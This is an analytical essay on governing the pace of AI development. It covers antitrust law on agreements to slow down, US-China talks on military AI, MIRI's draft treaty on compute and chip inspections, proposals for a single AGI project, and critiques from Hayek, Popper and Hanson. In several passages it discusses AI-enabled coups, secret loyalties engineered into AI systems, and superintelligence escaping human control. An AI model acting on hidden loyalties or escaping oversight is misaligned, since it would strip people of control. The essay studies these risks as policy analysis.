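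Biological threats may be harder to defend against than software ones. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but people can't install air filters in every school that quickly, and a new vaccine needs factories and willing patients. Someone could release a dangerous virus before these defences were in place. Buterin's list of defences is a good guide to what to build, but it doesn't show that people will build them in time. The market alone will supply too few air filters, because most of the benefit of a school's filter goes to people who didn't pay for it.

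The balance between attack and defence probably differs from one field to another, which weakens any general rule about how many AI developers there should be. A world with many developers might handle forged videos and software flaws well and still need strict common controls on AI that can help design a biological virus.

### How competition law treats a slowdown

A company can legally delay its own model, but it may break the law if it agrees with a rival that both will delay. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts treat some kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification, and judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

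Antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors simply to produce less as illegal in itself, and a court could see an agreement to slow AI development that way. The law firm Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument would then make it lawful. An agreement to do safety research together, with each company free to set its own timetable, would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge.

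American courts have heard safety arguments for limiting competition before. In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. Engineers who wanted safer buildings could ask for stricter building codes and still compete on price.

Courts are right to be suspicious of such agreements, because companies can profit from them without making anyone safer. Suppose two AI companies each spend $10 billion a year on new models, mostly to keep up with each other. If they agree to skip a year, each saves $10 billion and goes on selling its old model, even if neither does any safety research. A judge can't tell from the companies' enthusiasm whether they are preventing a shared harm, like fish farmers who agree to clean their lake, or limiting competition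 for profit, like fish farmers who agree to raise prices, and they could be doing both.

AI companies have nonetheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators had already tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Critics on the left and the right object. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford the rules Amodei wants. It adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture a reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic.

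Current and former officials have also been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him alongside Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who says the law already permits real cooperation on safety. In 2014, for example, the two agencies told companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. AI companies could probably warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models on the same basis. But that guidance covered threats and weaknesses, and it doesn't settle whether companies may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

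The Manhattan Institute proposes legal protection for AI companies that cooperate on safety, and legal protection against the theft of their models, if they release capable open models in return. New competitors could build on those models while the leading companies cooperated. This would reduce the danger of a cartel, but it would also mean that more powerful models could not be recalled after release.

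Congress could avoid much of the problem by setting the limits itself. Companies that obey the same law don't need a private agreement, and a law would also bind a company like Meta that sees no need to slow down. In his November essay, Amodei asks the government to block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match. The large companies would still try to influence the law, but they would have to do so partly in public, where smaller rivals could object.

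An American law or agreement wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who by Amodei's estimate are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. If the Chinese developers kept the same pace, American companies could spend those months on safety work, but then they would have to let China take the lead or start racing again.

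## Proposals to centralize the steering of AI

One country's laws can't slow down another country's developers, so several proposals would centralize steering by giving one body authority across countries over who may build advanced AI and for what purposes. The body might only enforce a ban on one kind of weapon, or it might inspect data centres under a treaty, run the only project allowed to build the most powerful systems, or have final authority over everything. A body with more authority could end more kinds of harmful competition, but it could also do more damage if the wrong people controlled it.

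### Banning a few kinds of system

Suppose two hostile armies use AI to pick targets. An officer needs five minutes to check each target, so an army that drops the check can fire first. Both armies would rather keep the check, to stop a software fault from starting a war, but neither wants to be slower. A ban on AI that attacks without human approval would end this race without restricting other competition between them. The race may already have begun. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes efforts by China's army to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

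Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed such a limit in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA points out that the two governments left this out of their written statements, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would check compliance. The governments also haven't defined a major action or said how much a human has to do. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour, or one every 18 seconds, could satisfy the agreement without really deciding anything.

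Some people want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Tens of thousands signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, demanded a ban again in November 2026. Such a ban would be much harder to enforce than a ban on one use of AI, because nobody knows which training run will produce a superintelligence, and punishing the developer afterwards may be impossible. Someone would have to stop the work earlier, which requires inspectors.

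### A treaty with inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty for this purpose. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) begin with a trap in which no state gains from a machine that escapes everyone's control, but each fears falling behind its rivals. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but others continued, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

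The draft treaty would mainly limit the computing used to train AI. It would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for any training run above 10²². These limits are low, since developers had already trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would permit narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

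Inspectors can't see a training run from outside, so they would track the chips. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

This protection weakens as programmers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after three years the hidden cluster could train an equally capable model in about ten weeks. The draft therefore also bans or controls research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they think the alternative would eventually be to monitor people's home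 computers.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes who would hold these powers. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would decide unanimously. A technical body under it would inspect buildings, approve sales of chips and propose changes to the limits. Its director could tighten a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council agreed. Members could impose sanctions on a country trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack its facilities. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, during which the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

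The treaty could fail if a government hid chips or a country outside it caught up. Faulty intelligence could also lead a member to bomb a harmless data centre, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. Even a country that broke the treaty openly might succeed, because the chips would still exist and it could start training quickly. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to preserve the safe uses of AI.

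The draft treaty may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that the world had to stop before anyone trained a model that could do much of the work of AI research. After that, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be far more intrusive. By September 2026, Amodei was saying that AI already helped build its successors. If that help is substantial, the treaty would now need stronger powers than the draft gives it.

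### Where talks between the United States and China stand

MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign all this at once, so it proposes a sequence of steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips within their own borders. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other before large training runs, and would agree to binding limits last.

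The US and Chinese governments have taken a small step in this direction. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements, printed together in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the US version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese version uses "AI". Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

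In Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The governments have announced no limits on what either may train. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

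Both the American government and MIRI want to control chips, but for opposite reasons. Washington restricts sales to China to stay ahead, and in November it tightened the rules on Chinese customers who rent chips in other countries. MIRI would use this control to assure each country that the other had stopped. Washington's restrictions may undermine MIRI's plan. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of the chips it may still buy because it is trying to build its own. He thinks China is many years behind, but if it succeeds, inspectors will have to monitor a second supply chain.

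### One project instead of several

A treaty like MIRI's is meant to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, but other people want a single project to build it. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a programme would end the race between American companies, so no domestic rival could get ahead by taking fewer safety precautions. But the commission's aim was to win the race against China.

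The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman shows why the result could go either way. Take two American companies and a Chinese one, none of which knows how capable any of them is, and suppose each team considers a rival's success half as bad as a disaster. With *μ* = 1, the risk of disaster is 33 per cent. If the American companies merge and nothing else changes, the risk falls to zero. But if the merger turns a commercial race into a military one, so that each side considers losing as bad as a disaster, the risk rises to 50 per cent. (A merged project might also have a longer lead, which would allow it to be more careful.)

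Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging Western AGI projects into one would probably be a bad idea. They thought a merger might speed up China's efforts. It was unclear whether it would make secrets easier to protect, since there would be fewer sites to defend but spies would have one obvious target. They objected mainly that a merger would concentrate power, whereas a company with several close rivals can't easily use its AI against the rest of society.

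Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe the worst case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing a country has always needed many people to help, or at least not to resist. AI could remove that need if it did the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed one leader. Engineers could also build secret loyalties into systems that other people then use, or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself.

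Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody refuses is about 0.5 per cent. If AI takes over 45 of the jobs, only five people have to agree, and the chance rises to 59 per cent.

The three propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that auditors check it for secret loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the same capabilities. A central project could adopt all of these measures. The courts and the parliamentary opposition could each have their own inspectors inside the project and AI as good as the government's. But the government would have to accept these checks before it became powerful enough to act without anyone's consent.

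An international project would spread control among countries and remove the reason for a race if all the capable ones joined, but it wouldn't by itself solve the problem of making superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues reject it as a first step because no regulator or international body knows how to solve that problem, though they think such a project might be one of the conditions for ending their proposed treaty. Carlsmith told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that some of the scariest scenarios involve a rapid jump in ability, with superintelligence concentrated in one project before the rest of society has time to react.

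### The Gardener and the vulnerable world

Alexander's proposal goes furthest. He writes that the only way to stop competition from gradually eroding everything people value is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values", meaning a superintelligent AI with the right goals. Carlsmith comments that Alexander seems willing to "risk Stalin, at least substantially".

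Alexander expects technology to weaken the restraints on competition. An agreement to hold back fails if someone stronger stays outside it, so he thinks the only lasting protection is a power over everyone. In his view, a superintelligent AI could become that power first.

Yudkowsky reasons similarly, but about the next few years rather than the distant future. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky thinks somebody must use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world. His example is burning all the advanced chips, although he says he doesn't advocate this and only wants to show how much power a pivotal act would take.

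Bostrom gives a different argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would by default destroy the civilization that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anybody could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. People learned only by doing the physics that nuclear bombs require rare materials, so they couldn't have known beforehand that this ball wasn't black.

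Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization if they could. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

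If one person in a million would use the home-made bomb, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. Police who stopped 99 per cent of them would miss 80. To do better, the police would have to watch nearly everybody nearly all the time. Bostrom describes a device worn around the neck that would send video and sound to a monitoring station. Even if this system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people each year.

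Other black balls would call for different powers. If a weapon let whichever country struck first win a war outright, someone would have to restrain governments rather than watch private homes. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require much better policing and much stronger global governance. He treats this as a reason to re-examine the benefits and risks of surveillance and world government, but does not propose introducing them immediately.

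### From a common limit to one ruler

Even if Alexander is right that some competition must stop everywhere, it doesn't follow that one agency must rule, because a rule can bind every country without covering every subject. The Montreal Protocol dealt with the gases that damage the ozone layer and left its members free to disagree about everything else. A worldwide ban on designing certain viruses wouldn't require global control of wages or schoolbooks. Each country could even enforce the ban with its own police, provided that somebody checked that it was doing so.

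The disagreement is partly about words, since Bostrom defines a singleton broadly enough to include a sufficiently reliable treaty. Alexander's Gardener would do much more than such a treaty, because it would optimize the whole world for human values. Alexander's argument supports a power that no competitor can escape, but he gives no separate reason why that power should also decide what the world contains.

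A narrow task can still require broad power. To enforce even one rule against the strongest country, an agency has to be stronger than that country, and it could then enforce other rules too. As Carlsmith says of Yudkowsky's example, anyone who can burn all the chips can probably do much else. Even if the agency's founding document lists only one task, someone has to be able to stop the agency from doing more.

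Designers can try to give an institution the power to stop AI development without the power to direct it. MIRI's draft requires both the United States and China to approve each monitored training run, so neither can use the inspectors against the other. Buterin's proposed switch for AI chips has a similar safeguard. But under MIRI's arrangement either country can stop the system from working, and in an emergency the two might not agree in time.

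A Gardener would also have to control competition inside itself. If it were a government, its departments would compete for money and its officials for promotion, and those who liked power for its own sake might do best. If it were an AI that sent copies of itself to distant stars, some copies might change and outgrow the rest. Carlsmith doubts that anyone could suppress selection at every level, and asks whether people would want to, since the same measures could end learning and growth. Alexander is also inconsistent about how weak goodness is without a protector. He ends by imagining it as a god, Elua, who has somehow survived while the gods who opposed him met with accidents, and if goodness is that strong, people need a Gardener less than he says.

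### Whether a centre could know enough

Hayek's knowledge argument counts heavily against a Gardener that plans what everyone gets. The anarchist writer William Gillis (2018), in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, applies it even to a superintelligence. He argues that vastly more processing power wouldn't remove a central planner's disadvantage, because the planner would be trying to satisfy billions of people whose brains are hugely complex. It would have to use simplified models of them, which would fail in unusual cases.

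The usual reply is that a central authority can set limits without planning what happens within them. An inspector who enforces a ban on large training runs doesn't need to know how much tin a toymaker wants. Hayek himself, in his 1974 Nobel lecture, recommended that policymakers cultivate growth by providing the right environment, as a gardener does for plants. Hayek's gardener has little in common with Alexander's, but a superintelligent AI could in principle behave like Hayek's.

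Setting limits on training also requires knowledge, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They choose low limits because they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. If they are wrong, people will go without medicines and tools that would otherwise have been invented, and no one will be able to count the loss. The restrictions on research would require even more knowledge, because officials would have to decide whether an unfinished idea leads towards superintelligence or only towards a better medical program, often before the researcher knew.

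### Whether its mistakes would last

Popper wanted people to be able to notice a bad policy and remove whoever was responsible. MIRI's draft provides for some of this by protecting whistleblowers, holding a review conference every three years and letting the technical body revise most definitions. But test results for new models would be secret by default, to avoid spreading dangerous knowledge, so outsiders would struggle to show that a limit was too strict. The council decides unanimously, so either country could block a correction. Voters in other countries would have even less influence, although the rules would apply to them.

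If the whole world followed one rule, nobody could compare it with a different rule elsewhere. A council could partly make up for this by allowing trials, such as higher limits for a few closely watched laboratories. But it couldn't safely let one country ignore the limits to find out whether they were necessary. The best reason for a common rule in this field is that if one country released an uncontrollable AI, no country could then fix the mistake by copying a better example.

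### Whether someone would capture it

The danger of a coup is greater for a central project than for a treaty that stops everyone, because whoever captured the project would gain the most powerful AI in the world. Control of the inspectors MIRI proposes would bring lists of chips and researchers and the right to close buildings, which a government could use to persecute opponents, but it would not bring superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some authoritarian risk, but reply that, on the present course, a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it.

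That reply works only if the present course is likely to produce a superintelligence that somebody controls. If several companies stay close together, perhaps none will gain a decisive lead. Scher and colleagues need to show that one developer otherwise would, and readers who expect a long, close race have less reason to accept the risk.

Gillis would rather prevent concentration everywhere. He wants people to share discoveries openly and to punish severely anything that looks like a route to uncontested power. He thinks they needn't be cleverer than a would-be ruler if together they are too unruly and dangerous for it to fight. He also thinks new technology helps them, because a ruler has to defend against every method of attack while rebels need just one. But the same advantage would help the 8,000 people who want to blow up a city. Whether it makes the world freer or more vulnerable depends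 on what the cheap weapons can do and on how many people would use them against strangers. Somebody would also have to impose Gillis's severe penalties without becoming a ruler.

### Whether it would decay

Hanson's objection applies even to a well-meaning world government that nobody has captured. He claims that competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust cure for systems that rot or destroy themselves. A company that fills up with useless rules loses customers to a younger one, and an empire that can no longer defend itself gives way to its neighbours. A world government would have no neighbours, so its decay could continue until everything collapsed. He also suspects that central rulers would forbid people to settle distant places that are hard to control, which would remove the last chance of an outside rival.

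No world government has ever existed, so this is an inference from smaller systems. The replacement of decaying states has also been terrible for many of the people who lived through it, since neighbours often did it by conquest. Some organisations recover without being conquered, because members vote out the leaders or a crisis forces reform. Still, the pressure for such reforms often comes from rivals, and a government that compares itself only with its own past can find an excuse for almost any decline.

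Hanson accepts that systems of competition and cooperation are nested, and his claim concerns only the outermost one. If that system only limited a few kinds of AI, companies, countries and cultures would still compete inside it, and most decaying institutions would still have rivals. The treaty's inspectors could also decay, by growing careless or taking bribes. The treaty would then probably stop working and the race would resume, which would be bad but not a permanent tyranny.

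### When central control is worth its risk

Whether central control of AI is safer than dispersed development depends heavily on whether people can recover from failures. Suppose, for illustration, that dispersed development has a 30 per cent chance of failing badly, and that people can repair half of those failures. The risk of lasting failure is then 15 per cent. If a central body's failures are all permanent, it is safer only if its chance of failure is below 15 per cent, half that of dispersed development.

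Central control is safer than dispersed development when *p_c*(1 − *r_c*) is less than *p_d*(1 − *r_d*), where *p* is the chance of failure, *r* is the share of failures that people can repair, and the subscripts *c* and *d* stand for central control and dispersed development. In the table, *p_d* is always 30 per cent.

| Dispersed failures people can repair | Lasting risk when dispersed | Central body breaks even at, if its failures are permanent | Central body breaks even at, if people can repair half |
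|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Half | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| Nine in ten | 3% | 3% | 6% |

Bostrom's black ball belongs in the first row, where even an unreliable central body may be better than none. Most of the failures that concern Hayek and Popper, such as a bad product or a foolish school reform, belong in the last row. A central body could therefore deserve authority over research that might produce a catastrophic virus, but not over shopping agents or translation software.

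The risk of tyranny also grows with time. If a world government has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny, the cumulative risk reaches 15 per cent after about 32 years. A body with the same annual risk that closes after twenty years has a cumulative risk of about 10 per cent, if it does close. MIRI's treaty is supposed to end once researchers can make superintelligence safe, but this could take decades, and the officials who run it may be slow to agree that this has happened.

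A treaty that collapses does less harm than a ruler nobody can remove. Suppose a treaty has a 40 per cent chance of collapsing and returning the world to the original race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of lasting failure. Collapse then contributes 6 percentage points of risk. A 2 per cent chance that someone permanently captures the inspectors brings the total to 8 per cent, if the treaty otherwise ends in safe AI. But the race may resume with more chips and greater hostility. If it is then twice as dangerous, the total is 14 per cent, only slightly below the 15 per cent risk without a treaty.

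Nobody knows the true figures, and the calculation treats all lasting failures as equally bad. People will accept more central control than the table suggests if they think extinction is much worse than a permanent but tolerable bureaucracy, and less if they think a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction.

### Limiting only some competitors

Carlsmith's position lies between Alexander's and Hanson's. In his 2025 talk, he expects agreements to prevent many negative-sum races but not to restrain power maximizers. He therefore thinks the best futures would require "a good deal" of constraint on competition, at least against power maximizers. He considers measures such as forbidding anyone to create these agents and enforcing limits on settling space, reproduction and military power.

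One listener suggested that people could then permit all values except those of power maximizers. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of values caused it, but said someone would have to check the other ways good values might lose. Another listener pointed out that real competitors would probably be only partly focused on maximizing power, at least at first. Carlsmith answered that the pressure towards power, and the case for limiting it, would exist all along. An authority would therefore have to judge matters of degree, such as how much a company may value growth for its own sake, and it could easily use that judgement against ordinary rivals.

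A third listener said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism. Carlsmith largely accepted the comparison and said that people need the right mix of control from above and freedom from below. He still finds the necessary powers frightening. Besides totalitarianism, he fears stagnation, incompetence and the way guilds and monopolies protect themselves by shutting out newcomers. He compares stopping dangerous competitors before they grow to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. A government that did the same could not be sure which competitors would have been power maximizers and which would simply have governed better.
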